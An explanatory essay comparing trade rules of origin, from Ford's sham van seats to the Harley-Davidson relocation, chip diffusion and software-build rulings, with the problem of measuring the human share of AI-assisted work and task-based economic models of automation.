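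But someone must decide what "simple" means, which brings back the judgment that the lookup removed. American regulations under NAFTA defined simple assembly as fitting together five or fewer parts. Energizer cited this definition because its flashlight had many more. Barnett refused to apply it to procurement, reasoning that the three countries might have relaxed their rules to encourage trade with each other. A numerical definition is also easy to get around, since a supplier with five parts can ship one of them in two pieces to exceed the limit.

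A tariff-shift test for AI-assisted work would credit people only when they moved the material from one listed category to another, such as from "draft" to "report". It would be easy to apply, but it would have the diamond problem. A mathematician who found and repaired the flaw in an AI system's proof would get no credit, because the result would still be a proof, while someone who pasted the correct proof into a journal template would get credit for turning a computer output into a manuscript.

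### Why there is no common rulebook

The rules of origin for ordinary trade, outside agreements such as NAFTA, are called non-preferential. Each government writes its own, so the same product can have one origin under US rules and another under EU rules. The WTO's Agreement on Rules of Origin was meant to end these differences. In July 1995, WTO members began a three-year program to agree on one set of non-preferential rules. They planned to work through the Harmonized System, using a change of heading or subheading as the test of origin wherever that worked, and percentages or named operations for the rest.

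They missed the deadline. A technical committee in Brussels settled many products and sent the disputes on to Geneva, where 94 "core policy issues" were still open in 2002. In 2007 the WTO's General Council let negotiators suspend work on those issues until it gave them guidance. WTO members have not agreed on a harmonized set of rules since, so they apply their own, subject to general duties such as administering them consistently.

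Some of the disputes were about products, especially machinery, because "assembly" can mean seven minutes with a screwdriver or months of skilled fitting. The larger obstacle was that the same rules were supposed to apply for every purpose, from ordinary tariffs to anti-dumping duties (extra charges on goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices). A government may want light assembly to confer origin when its own firms do it, but not when a foreign firm moves its last step across a border to escape an anti-dumping duty. Members couldn't agree on whether the common rules would bind them in such cases. A single official definition of the human share for labels, quotas and copyright would likely face the same difficulty.

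### Ford's temporary seats

The United States charges a 2.5% duty on imported passenger cars and 25% on imported cargo vans and trucks. The higher rate dates from a 1960s trade dispute with Europe over chicken. On a $20,000 van, the difference is $4,500.

From 2009 Ford imported a small van, the Transit Connect, from its factory in Turkey. Every van arrived with a second row of seats, and Ford declared them all as passenger vehicles. But many customers had ordered a two-seat cargo van. For those orders, a contractor at the port unbolted the rear seats, removed the seat belts, fixed a steel panel over the footwell and laid a cargo mat. Taking out the seats took less than a minute, and the contractor then recycled or scrapped them.

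Ford made these seats steadily cheaper. The first ones resembled the seats in its real passenger version. Later ones had no headrests, fewer support wires, cheaper fabric and an unpainted frame. Ford's engineers concluded that the seat still met safety standards after the last round of changes, but the company never tested it on consumers. Ford also considered attaching some windows with tape so that the contractor could remove them faster, but decided against it.

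Customs investigated in 2012 and charged a 25% duty. Ford sued and won in the trade court in 2017. Under a long-standing American rule, officials classify goods by their condition on arrival, and these vans arrived with seats, seat belts and child locks. Judge Barnett called Ford's conduct legitimate "tariff engineering", the practice of designing a product to fit a category with a lower duty.

The Federal Circuit reversed the trial judge in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019). The lower rate covers vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the judges read "designed" to include what the maker intended. They conceded that the van's structure favored Ford, since it shared a chassis and drivetrain with the Focus, a passenger car. But they found that the other evidence weighed against Ford, and they called the second-row seats a sham. Ford had signed a contract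 to have all of those seats removed before anyone ordered or built the vans in question, and its brochures marketed the vehicle as a cargo van.

The court based its ruling on the wording of one tariff heading. It left open the government's broader argument that the seats were a "disguise or artifice", which could have become a general rule against products disguised for inspection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still objected that the ruling upended settled principles and left importers unsure what they owed. The court declined to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in June 2020. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced that Ford would pay $365 million to settle civil penalty claims over the vans.

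The seats Ford added were physical, but they served only to relabel the van. They changed which line of the tariff schedule the van matched on one day in Baltimore, and the customer received the same cargo van that would have arrived without them. The equivalent in AI-assisted work would be a firm that employs a reviewer so that it can call its output human-reviewed. An inspector who visited at the right time would find the reviewer at a desk, even though nobody reads the reviewer's comments.

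Inspecting the van alone could not have settled the matter, so Customs won with the disposal contract, the brochures and the vehicle identification numbers that marked which vans would lose their seats. A firm whose reviewer is only for show would leave similar evidence, such as a log showing that it released each document before the reviewer opened it.

### Harley-Davidson's move to Thailand

In June 2018 the United States put new duties on European steel and aluminum. The European Union responded with an extra 25% duty on a list of American products, including large motorcycles, and scheduled another 25% for 2021 at the latest. The duty on a Harley-Davidson rose from 6% to 31% on June 22 and was due to reach 56%.

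Three days later the company told shareholders in a filing with the US securities regulator that the new duty would cost about $2,200 per motorcycle. The company said it would move production for the European market to its plants outside the United States "to avoid the tariff burden", and it chose its factory in Thailand.

Under EU law, a product originates in the country where it was last substantially processed, if that processing was "economically justified". Since 2016 a further regulation has excluded any operation whose purpose was to avoid EU trade measures from counting as economically justified. Belgium, where the motorcycles entered the EU, certified them as Thai in 2019. In 2021 the European Commission told Belgium to withdraw the certificates. Four member states had opposed the decision, and the Commission took the silence of the other 23 as consent.

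In *Harley-Davidson Europe and Neovia Logistics Services International v Commission* (2023), Harley-Davidson argued before the EU General Court that "the purpose" should mean something close to the only purpose, as in earlier versions of the law, and that it had real commercial reasons for producing in Thailand. The court read the phrase as the "principal or dominant" purpose. Because the company had announced the move days after the duty, it had to prove that it had moved mainly for some other reason.

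The company could not do so. Its explanations to Belgian officials dated from months after the announcement, and it produced no board minutes showing an earlier decision, only general statements about growing abroad. The Thai factory had started production in 2018 and served only certain Asian markets that year. At the hearing the company conceded that the duties had "accelerated" its decision.

On appeal, the Advocate General of the EU Court of Justice, who gives the judges a non-binding opinion, sided with Harley-Davidson. A summary on VATupdate (2024) reports her view that the regulation prohibits circumvention, which involves manipulating origin, but not avoidance in general. The court rejected that reading in November 2024. Mayer Brown's *Court of Justice Rules on Harley-Davidson Relocation Appeal* (2024) describes the judgment as confirming that the company bears the burden of proof.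 According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *EU Customs Origin Rules Tighten* (2024), when the last processing doesn't count, officials use a fallback rule, which for many goods gives origin to the country that supplied the major portion of the materials.

The case depended on a restructuring that moved real work from American workers to Thai workers. The General Court held that Harley-Davidson's arguments about how real and substantial the Thai production was could not affect the outcome. If a rival had moved to the same industrial estate a year earlier to save on wages, and its workers did identical work on identical parts, its motorcycles could count as Thai while Harley-Davidson's did not. This may be a reasonable way to decide who should pay a retaliatory duty, but it fails as a measure of where people did the work, because the answer can differ when the work is the same.

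### Transshipped goods

A cruder way to change a product's declared origin is to send it through a third country and export it from there under new papers. Under American law, goods that pass through a country without a substantial transformation keep their old origin and owe the duty that goes with it. An importer who fraudulently misstates the origin can face a penalty of up to the full domestic value of the goods.

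In July 2025 President Trump added a 40% duty on goods that Customs found had been transshipped to evade that year's country-by-country tariffs. The order didn't define "transshipped," so importers couldn't be sure whether it covered only relabeling or also light assembly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind these tariffs doesn't authorize tariffs, which left the 40% duty without a legal basis. The older rules on origin and false declarations still apply.

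Anti-dumping law handles light assembly more carefully. The US Commerce Department can extend an anti-dumping duty to products that a company finishes in a third country if the work there is minor. Officials mostly examine the work, including the investment in the plant, the nature of the process and how much value it adds. They can also consider trade patterns and ties between the companies.

### Should motive count?

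The best argument for motive tests is that nobody can list every way around the rules in advance. If lawmakers exclude repackaging, dilution and five-part assembly, importers will find a method that isn't on the list, such as adding a sixth part. NAFTA therefore barred, along with dilution, any production or pricing practice meant to get around its origin rules. A government that retaliates against one country also needs some protection against companies that move the last production step to a neighboring country, or the measure will soon affect only companies that can't move.

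There is also a practical argument for the EU's version. Companies nearly always have several reasons for building or using a factory, so a rule that covered only moves with no other purpose would rarely apply. Under the EU's version, officials must also establish a company's intention from objective evidence, as Chambers' *No circumvention of EU tariffs by relocating production* points out, and in this case they had the shareholder filing.

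The objection is that avoiding a 25% duty is an ordinary business reason. Companies choose sites for wages, taxes, shipping costs and tariffs, and nobody thinks moving a factory to save on wages is unjustified. The Advocate General made this point. The EU's rule is also selective. Mayer Brown notes that it applies to imports and doesn't cover companies that move production into the EU, even purely to escape the duty.

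Motive tests are also easier to pass for companies that don't disclose their reasons. Harley-Davidson supplied the main evidence against itself by explaining its plans to investors. Better-advised companies will now write vaguer filings and keep board minutes that cite wages as a reason for moving production. Suspicious timing can still shift the burden of proof to the company, but a company could wait a year to avoid suspicion.

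## Process rules for copiers, chips, cloth and software

An official can apply a process test without the company's accounts or board minutes, by walking through the factory to see whether the named operation, such as weaving, takes place there. Governments write these tests as positive lists of operations that confer origin or negative lists of operations that don't.

LaNasa (1995), in *An Evaluation of the Uses and Importance of Rules of Origin*, praises process tests as clear, precise and easy to fit to one product, but argues against making them the main test. Nobody could write rules for every traded product and keep them all up to date. Officials also depend on the industry for technical knowledge, and few outsiders understand the wording well enough to notice whom it favors. LaNasa thinks the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, may be greater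 with process tests than with a general standard, because a court applying a general standard at least hears both sides.

### Copiers from California

In the 1980s the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the EU, charged anti-dumping duties on Japanese photocopiers. The Japanese company Ricoh also assembled copiers in Irvine, California, and sold them in Europe. The duties didn't apply to American copiers. According to Tech Monitor, a technology news service, Ricoh seemed to be exempt under the general standard, because the copiers had undergone their last major transformation in California. Officials from the European Commission, the EC's executive, inspected the plant and concluded that the copiers were still Japanese.

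The European Commission then issued a negative list, *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 2071/89* (1989). Under it, a country does not become a copier's origin if the maker does no more there than assemble the machine and make its wiring harness, drum, rollers, side plates, roller bearings, screws and nuts. The Commission reasoned that this work was far less important than making the circuit boards, lenses, motors and high-voltage generators.

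Inama (1998), in *Globalization and the International Trading System*, a study for the United Nations trade agency, describes the rule as general in its wording but "essentially tailored" to Ricoh. The list supports this view, since a general rule about copiers would have little need to mention screws and nuts. The EC extended its duty to the Californian copiers, although a good deal of their value was presumably American.

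The Commission also lacked a clear mandate. The Committee on Origin did not give the proposal a favorable opinion, so the Commission sent it to the Council, where the member governments sit. When the Council had done nothing for three months, the Commission adopted the rule itself. Silence was also enough for the Commission to act in the Harley-Davidson case three decades later.

European producers faced a looser standard. Rank Xerox was among the companies that requested the duties, and Inama reports that at least one Rank Xerox factory built copiers mostly from Japanese parts. The Commission still accepted the company as a domestic producer, partly because it had manufactured in the Community for so long.

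A negative list also leaves some cases undecided. The copier rule applies when a plant performs "only" the listed operations, so it doesn't settle whether a copier would be American if the plant also wound its own motors. The WTO's Agreement on Rules of Origin now discourages such lists, and allows a negative standard only to clarify a positive one or where no positive one is needed.

LaNasa worries about technical wording, and LaNasa's own article misreads the copier rule. It says the rule denies origin to plants that install an optical system, but in the regulation "incorporating an optical system" only describes the type of copier. If a specialist in origin law can misread a one-page rule, the public is unlikely to notice a rule written for one company.

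### Where a chip is made

Chipmakers form circuits on a silicon wafer in a fabrication plant. One step, diffusion, adds small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to selected areas of the silicon. Another plant, often in another country, cuts up the wafer, packages the chips and tests them. In *EC Origin Rules for Local Content* (1988), a written answer in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, the government confirmed that packaging, usually called assembly, was then enough to make a chip European.

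*Commission Regulation (EEC) No 288/89* (1989) replaced assembly with diffusion as the last substantial operation in making a chip. The European Commission reasoned that diffusion is technically sophisticated, needs a large investment in research, and completes the "intelligent contribution" to the chip, giving it all its functions. The Commission considered assembly and testing, which come later, too minor to count.

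Inama points out that assembly and testing use more labor than diffusion and can add at least as much value. The new rule favored European companies such as Siemens, which carried out diffusion in the EC and sent the wafers abroad for assembly. Most of their Japanese rivals did the reverse. Chips that Siemens assembled outside Europe now counted as European, while those that the Japanese firms assembled inside Europe no longer did.

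The rule also helped the Commission with its anti-dumping cases against Japanese memory chips. Such cases require an injured domestic industry. According to the European Commission, the complainants in one case were Motorola's British arm, Siemens, SGS and Thomson. Some European customs offices had been treating assembly as decisive. Inama notes that, on that view, the only chip industry in the Community would have belonged to Japanese companies.

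But a rule can be defensible even if it suits the people who wrote it. The US Commerce Department had no reason to help Siemens, yet in 1986 it also decided that diffusion determined a chip's origin in anti-dumping cases. The US Customs Service used assembly and testing for its own purposes, so a chip could have two origins within one government. The diffusion rule also applied to every chipmaker and specified what they had to do. The copier rule is much harder to defend, because it was aimed at one company and excluded what that company was doing.

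### New plants, old laboratories

Companies responded quickly. When the Commission made its decision, NEC was the only Japanese company fabricating chips in the EC, at a plant in Scotland, according to Tech Monitor. Fujitsu assembled chips in Ireland, and Toshiba and Hitachi assembled them in West Germany. Texas Instruments, an American company, soon announced a $250 million wafer plant in Avezzano, Italy, and Fujitsu was reportedly ready to spend about $100 million.

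Yoffie (1993), in *Foreign Direct Investment in Semiconductors*, counted ten fabrication plants that Japanese firms had proposed for Europe by 1990. Most of the companies committed $200 million to $400 million each. Their managers told Yoffie that Japan was the better place to produce, in both cost and control, and that they were investing abroad mainly because of trade friction.

The origin rule was one of several causes. Companies also feared that the single European market planned for 1992 would shut out foreigners, and some wanted to be closer to their customers. Toshiba announced a European plant after the rule changed and then postponed it indefinitely. Still, the rule seems to have changed where chips were made as well as how they were labeled. A chip that counted as European because its maker had built a plant in Avezzano had undergone its most demanding manufacturing steps in Europe.

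The Commission had chosen diffusion partly because of the research and intelligence behind it, but companies could move the furnaces to Europe and leave the researchers in Japan. Yoffie found that Japanese firms kept nearly all their significant research on memory chips at home. Whenever officials choose a named operation as a stand-in for what they care about, such as skill, companies can move the operation without moving the skill.

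A company can also move only part of an operation. Yoffie describes Toshiba plants in the United States that took mostly finished wafers from Japan and performed the last two or three of more than 200 steps. Toshiba did this to customize chips for American buyers, not to get around a rule. But an official deciding whether such a plant "fabricates" chips would have to decide how much work is enough, as a judge does under the general standard.

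### Cutting, sewing and weaving

Until 2005 the United States limited garment imports from many countries, so a shirt's origin could decide whether it was allowed in. In 1984 the Customs Service adopted a stricter test for textiles, which LaNasa describes as requiring both a new article and substantial manufacturing. Under this test, a garment's origin was usually the place where workers cut the cloth. Hong Kong firms cut cloth at home, sent the pieces to mainland China for sewing, and shipped the shirts under Hong Kong's quota.

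In a 1994 law that took effect in July 1996, Congress changed which operation determined a textile product's origin. Most garments now took their origin from the country where workers sewed them together. Fabric and a list of simpler goods, such as bed linen and scarves, took theirs from the country where a mill wove or knitted the cloth. The Hong Kong shirts became Chinese in origin, although the same people cut and sewed them as before. Pillowcases, which a court had once treated as a new article, now had the same origin as their cloth.

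The change angered the European Community. Italian firms bought plain silk from China, dyed and printed it, and sold it as Italian scarves. Under the new rule the scarves were Chinese, so they lost their free access to the American market and had to carry a Chinese label. The EC complained to the WTO in 1997 and reached a settlement, then complained again in 1998 because Congress had not changed the law. In 2000 Congress restored European origin for such goods if a company both dyed and printed the fabric and carried out at least two other listed finishing operations, such as bleaching, shrinking or embossing.

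The American government therefore classified a scarf printed in Italy on Chinese silk as Italian in early 1996, Chinese in 1997 and Italian again by 2001, though the printers did the same work throughout.

The 2000 exception for scarves and bed linen left out goods made of cotton or wool. Indian mills sold cotton cloth to factories in other countries, and when those factories made it into sheets, the sheets still counted as Indian and used up India's quota. India took the United States to the WTO, arguing that the rules served to protect American textile producers and drew arbitrary lines between similar products.

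The panel rejected the complaint in June 2003. It held that during the negotiations over common rules, governments were free, within certain limits, to choose their own criteria, change them over time and apply different criteria to different goods. It found that India had not proved that the United States had exceeded those limits. India did not appeal. The quotas expired at the start of 2005, which removed most of what the dispute was about.

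The panel's decision leaves little protection against capture. A government may not use origin rules to pursue trade objectives, but a complainant has to prove that it did, and the government can nearly always give a respectable technical reason for preferring weaving to printing or sewing to cutting. India gained nothing by relying on the legal argument, whereas the EC got its exception by bargaining.

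### The software build

American agencies making larger purchases must generally buy products from the United States or from countries that have a suitable trade agreement with it. China and India have no such agreement, so software companies that employ programmers there ask U.S. Customs and Border Protection, the successor to the Customs Service, which country their programs come from.

Formally, Customs applies the general standard of a new name, character or use. In practice, it looks for one operation, the build, in which software tools turn programmers' source code into object code that a computer can run. Customs established this approach in a 2012 advisory ruling for a company called Talend. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Software comes from the place where it's converted into object code* explains that origin depended on where the build occurred, not on where programmers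 had written the code.

A ruling from August 2025 shows how this works. AvePoint, an American company, asked about the FLY Server, a program that moves documents from older systems into Microsoft's. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025) gives the share of development hours at each stage:

| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
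| Research | 18% | 2% |
| Prototype of the user interface | 10% | 0% |
| Specifications and architecture | 10% | 0% |
| Writing source code | 5% | 20% |
| Software build | 15% | 0% |
| Testing | 5% | 10% |
| Preparing for release | 5% | 0% |
| Total | 68% | 32% |

Customs ruled that the last substantial transformation happened in the United States. It relied on the build, which accounted for 15% of the hours, and not on the 68%, which would also have supported this result. It reasoned that the build changes the name from source code to object code, the character from computer code to finished software, and the use from instructions to an executable program. The notice cites earlier rulings that reached the same result for code written wholly or partly in Malaysia, China and Canada.

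The table may be only a rough guide. When AvePoint asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection about a different product in 2013, it reported the same totals, 68% and 32%. The agency noted that the company had supplied no documents to support the figures, and presumed them correct. The outcome did not depend on them, so nobody had much reason to check.

Building the FLY Server took real work by an American team, which combined the modules, fixed incompatibilities and rewrote code where necessary. A build can also involve almost no human work. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of Unifyia Platform Software* (2025) concerns an identity-checking program. Its maker designed it in the United States and had 80% of the source code written in India. The American team cleaned up and debugged the code, then authorized its transfer to an automated service that converted it to object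 code. Customs found that the last transformation was this conversion, which took place on an American platform or server.

By the same reasoning, the program would become Indian if the company kept every employee on the same task but rented a server in Mumbai for the conversion. The change would take an engineer a few minutes and leave the program identical. The ruling would also be the same whether the programmers in India had written the code themselves or used an AI system.

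The rulings also seem inconsistent with the *Energizer* decision, in which Judge Barnett found no change of use because the parts were already made for that flashlight. The FLY Server's source code could likewise be used only for the FLY Server before anyone compiled it, so it's hard to see why compiling changed its use if assembling the flashlight parts didn't change theirs.

### What makes a step hard to fake

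Yoffie estimates that an efficient wafer plant cost about $30 million in 1970 and that an advanced one averaged $650 million by 1992. A company wouldn't spend that much to change an origin label unless the label were worth a great deal, so one that does spend it has usually moved real production. Moving a software build, by contrast, costs almost nothing. Cutting and sewing fall in between, since a garment firm can move its sewing to another country in months.

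An outsider must also be able to verify that the step took place. At a wafer plant, they can check the building, payroll, suppliers and electricity bill. The evidence for a software build is a log on a server that the company controls or rents, which is weaker, although a third party could hold the log.

The step should also be one that the product needs, because companies tend to carry out unnecessary steps badly. Every working chip needs dopants, so a chipmaker has no reason to fake diffusion. But Ford's cargo vans didn't need rear seats, so Ford fitted cheap ones.

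Judging by these cases, similar conditions should apply to a rule that names a step people must perform in AI-assisted work. A requirement that a person "approve" each report is like the software build, because one click satisfies it. A hospital could instead require a radiologist to record a reading of each scan before the software shows the AI's result. That takes minutes per scan, and the software can log the order of events. If the AI is often wrong, the hospital also has its own reasons to want a careful reading.

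A process test shows only whether a step was done, even if that step is costly, visible and necessary. If a wafer plant replaces half its workers with robots, it still performs diffusion, and its chips keep the same origin. The test can establish that people did a particular task, but not how much of the total work they did.

### When the step goes out of date

In the early 1970s, American chipmakers could cut total manufacturing costs by up to half by sending assembly to low-wage countries, according to Yoffie. By 1992, automation had reduced direct labor to about 10 to 20 cents per chip in Southeast Asia and 12 to 50 cents in the United States. Critics of the diffusion rule had complained that it ignored assembly, the labor-intensive stage, but automation was already weakening that argument for an assembly rule.

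Careful wording can help a rule last. The Commission defined diffusion by its result, the selective introduction of a dopant, rather than by the furnaces companies traditionally used. Chipmakers now add most dopants by firing ions into the silicon. Engineers wouldn't call this diffusion, but the definition still covers it.

The wording could not protect the rule from a change in how firms divide the work. In 1989 most large chipmakers designed and fabricated their own chips. Today companies such as Qualcomm design chips in the United States and pay plants in Asia to fabricate them. In April 2025, while China was charging a 125% tariff on American goods, its semiconductor industry association told members to declare the place of wafer fabrication as a chip's origin. Under this rule, American designers' work on a chip fabricated in Taiwan does not affect its origin. InnovationAus' *US outsourced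 chipmakers will escape China’s tariffs* reports that American firms that outsource fabrication were therefore exempt. Trivium China's *China says 125% tariff will hit US-origin chips* names Texas Instruments and Intel, which fabricate in the United States, among the firms exposed to the tariff.

The EU may also have changed its rule to again accept the kind of work it excluded in 1989. The Trade Hub's *Electronic integrated circuits*, a tariff database entry, lists a change of heading or semiconductor assembly as an EU origin rule for chips.

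The software rule is becoming outdated faster. Customs still explains the difference between source code and object code by citing a law review note from 1983, when a program typically had one source and one compiled version. Some of Unifyia's code is in JavaScript, which a web browser normally translates while the program runs. A literal reading of the rule would place the origin of that code wherever the customer is.

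The step a rule names could become obsolete within a few years in AI-assisted work. Suppose a regulator requires a person to check every citation in a legal brief because AI systems sometimes invent cases. If the systems later become more reliable than the checkers, the law firm no longer needs the step and has reason to assign it to whoever can click through the list fastest. The regulator could then name a new step, but it would need the industry's advice on which one.

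## Shares of tasks in economic models of automation

A process test can establish that a person carried out one named step, but it doesn't cover the others. Economists who study automation try to cover every step by treating a job, a product or a whole economy as a collection of tasks and asking which ones people do and which machines do. The result is a percentage, which can be mistaken for the human share of the work.

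### People above the line, machines below it

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, set out a version that much later work builds on. Their example, like the customs officer's, is a shirt. Someone has to design it, spin the yarn, and weave and dye the cloth, but also keep the accounts, find buyers and arrange transport. Either people or capital, which here means machines and software, can do each of these tasks. The model has four parts:

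1. All the tasks lie along a line, in order of how well people do them compared with machines. The line runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always 1.
2. A boundary, I, divides the line. Machines do the tasks below I because they can, and because they cost less there. Only people can do the tasks above it.
3. Automation moves I up, and machines take over tasks that people used to do.
4. New tasks that suit people, such as computerized design in textiles, raise N. Because the line keeps its length, the oldest tasks drop off the bottom.

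In the simplest case, labor's share of income, meaning the part of what production earns that workers receive as pay, is

labor share = N − I

which is also the share of tasks that people do. If the line runs from 9 to 10 and the boundary is at 9.4, machines do 40% of the tasks and workers earn 60% of the income. If automation moves the boundary to 9.5, workers' share falls to 50%. If firms then add enough new tasks to move the top of the line to 10.1, it returns to 60%.

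The equality depends on the assumption that firms spend a fixed part of their budget on each task. When a task becomes half as expensive, they buy twice as much of it, so it still takes up the same part of the budget. Equal lengths of the line therefore earn equal amounts.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms shift from one task toward another when relative prices change. The simplest case has σ = 1. For any other value, the labor share also depends on prices:

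labor share = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − Γ) ÷ Γ) × p^(1 − σ)]

Γ is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at each one. The other new term, p, is the cost of machines relative to people for the same amount of work. When σ is 1, p drops out.

Suppose Γ is 60% and p starts at 1, so workers earn 60%. If machines then become ten times cheaper, workers' share rises to 70% with σ = 0.8, the value Acemoglu and Restrepo use for American industries. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes σ = 0.3, which gives 88%. Workers have not taken any tasks back from machines in either case. Their share rises because the lower price leads firms to spend less in total on machines' tasks, even though they use more of them.

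Profit also makes labor's share of income differ from the share of tasks people do. The model assumes competitive markets, where all income goes either to workers or to owners of capital as a normal return. A firm that can raise its prices without losing its customers earns more than that return, so labor's share of income falls even though people do the same tasks.

### Working backward from wages

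Acemoglu and Restrepo built the framework to explain wages. Total private-sector pay per head of the US population grew by 2.5% a year from 1947 to 1987 but only 1.33% a year from 1987 to 2017, and almost stopped growing after 2000. To measure automation's role in the slowdown, they needed to know how the share of tasks done by people had changed in each industry, but nobody records this.

"Automation and New Tasks" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) infers changes in tasks from changes in each US industry's labor share. It subtracts the part of the change that prices could explain and attributes the rest to tasks, counting a remaining fall as automation and a remaining rise as new tasks. By this method, automation reduced the demand for labor by 0.48% a year from 1947 to 1987, and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%.

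That is a sensible way to study wages, but it makes the share of tasks in their data an income share with a price correction, so restructuring can change it. For example, an industry might have value added (sales minus purchases from other firms) of $100 million, of which $60 million goes to wages. If it moves workers who earn $10 million to a temporary help agency's payroll, as American manufacturers did on a large scale, its wages fall to $50 million and its value added falls to $90 million, so its labor share falls from 60% to 56%.

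The method would count that fall as automation, although the same people still work at the same machines. The total for the whole economy would still be correct, because the agency's income is mostly wages. But the method would record this offset as a shift between industries, and the spurious automation would stay in the results.

### A 40-hour job

The shares of tasks, hours, cost and income can differ widely even within one job. For example, a worker has a 40-hour week with four tasks, which take 20, 10, 6 and 4 hours. An AI system takes over the last two, so the worker, who earns $50 an hour, now works 30 hours. The AI system costs $100 a week, and the week's output brings in $2,500.

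| Human share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Hours | 30 of the 40 the job used to take | 75% |
| Cost | $1,500 of $1,600 | 94% |
| Income | $1,500 of $2,500 | 60% |

Cost and income differ because the firm keeps $900 as profit.

Suppose an AI system does two of the four tasks in a job, and those two tasks take 25% of the hours. If a manager splits each of them in two, so that "prepare invoices" becomes "fill in invoices" and "send invoices", the AI system's share of tasks rises from 50% to 67%, but its share of hours stays at 25%. A manager who wanted AI to look less important could instead merge the two original tasks into one, which would lower its share of tasks to 33%.

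In the theory, splitting a task can't change its share, because cutting a stretch of the line in two doesn't change its total length. But a real job description is a list of tasks, and someone has to assign each task a length. Counting parts caused the same problem in the flashlight case.

Firms also redraw tasks for good reasons. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues describe a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. An AI system can do the middle three steps in one run, with the data scientist checking only the report. That is three of the five steps, or 60%. But the data scientist now has three tasks: defining the question, getting a sound report from the AI system, and presenting it. AI is involved in one of those, or 33%. In this model, firms choose how to bundle steps into tasks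 while they decide where to use AI, so the number of tasks is partly a result of automation.

The order of tasks also affects how much of the work people give to AI. Someone preparing a lecture does the research, slides and examples one after another, so they can hand them to AI together and check once. A tutor does similar work in short bursts between a student's questions. Demirer and colleagues found that among occupations with the same share of tasks suited to AI, those where the suitable tasks are scattered use AI for less of their work. This evidence is suggestive, because they used GPT to order each occupation's tasks.

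### Time weights from O\*NET

Most researchers take their list of tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about 900 occupations into 18,796 tasks. They usually combine it with ratings of exposure. A task is exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering its quality, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. Records of actual use are a separate kind of evidence.

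O\*NET's surveys ask workers how often they do each task and how important it is, but not how long it takes, so researchers have had to improvise task weights. In the best-known exposure study, from 2023, Eloundou and colleagues gave each task that O\*NET classes as core a weight of 1 and each supplemental task a weight of one half.

In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) use the answers about frequency instead. They convert each answer into a number of times a year, from 1 for the rarest tasks to 2,080 for hourly ones, and divide that by the occupation's total. On this measure, the three largest tasks make up about 31% of the work in an average occupation.

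They have to assume that every task takes equally long each time, which they concede may undercount rare but slow work. When they instead let non-routine tasks take twice as long as routine ones, the new weights still followed the old ones closely (R² = 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match). When non-routine tasks took five times as long, R² fell to 0.56.

Frequency weights also fail the splitting test. If the worker in the 40-hour job does each of the four tasks once a day, each task gets a weight of 25%, the same as in a simple count. Splitting the AI system's tasks would again raise its share from 50% to 67%.

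Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, try to supply the missing durations. For every pair of tasks in an occupation, they ask a language model which one takes longer to do once, and they turn the answers into a ranking. They then solve for a set of durations that fits the ranking and, multiplied by the frequencies, fills a seven-hour working day. The results change the picture for some occupations:

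| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Massage therapists spend most of their day on massage, though AI could help them with treatment plans and records. Actuaries have many small tasks that involve talking to people, and a few large ones, such as calculating premiums, that AI could speed up. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weighted tasks by time, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped off the list, nine of them clerical or customer service jobs. Journalists and government reports have repeated such lists, so the choice of weights has probably affected which workers policymakers worry about.

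To check the ranking, the researchers asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank their own tasks. The method agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker did. This is encouraging evidence for the order of the tasks, but it doesn't test the hours. For 64% of occupations, no set of durations fitted the whole ranking, so the researchers had to drop part of it.

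Still, a fixed working day is the right basis for a measure that shouldn't change when tasks are relabeled. If someone splits a task in two, the halves have to share the same seven hours with everything else, so the result should stay roughly the same as long as the language model estimates less time for each half than for the whole task.

Researchers also have to decide how much a partly exposed task counts. Many tasks are in a middle class, where AI could halve the time only with extra software or the ability to interpret images. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the 2023 ratings with different weights for this class and counted the American workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The count was 5.5 million with a weight of zero, 36.2 million with a weight of one half, and 74.1 million with full weight. They argue that no data can settle which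 weight is right. Measuring the human share would require a similar decision for every task that a person and an AI system do together, such as a letter that the AI system drafts and the person rewrites.

### Old weights and new weights

Perfect time records wouldn't settle the matter, because AI changes how long the tasks take. The 75% human share of hours in the 40-hour job is based on hours from before the AI system arrived. If the system finishes its two tasks in ten minutes, the human share of current hours is over 99%. Measured by cost share, AI also seems to do less of the work as it becomes cheaper, as in the market-report example.

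According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same period. Judged by their share of income, computers would seem to matter less now than in 2000.

Old weights have the opposite fault, because they miss work that people take on only after AI makes it quick. Say the worker still spends 30 hours on the first two tasks, but now has the AI system do ten times as much of the other two. A person working at the old speed would have needed 100 hours for those two tasks, so the AI system has done 100 of 130 hours' worth of work, or 77%. Its share of this job is therefore 25%, 77% or less than 1%, depending on the quantities and speeds used.

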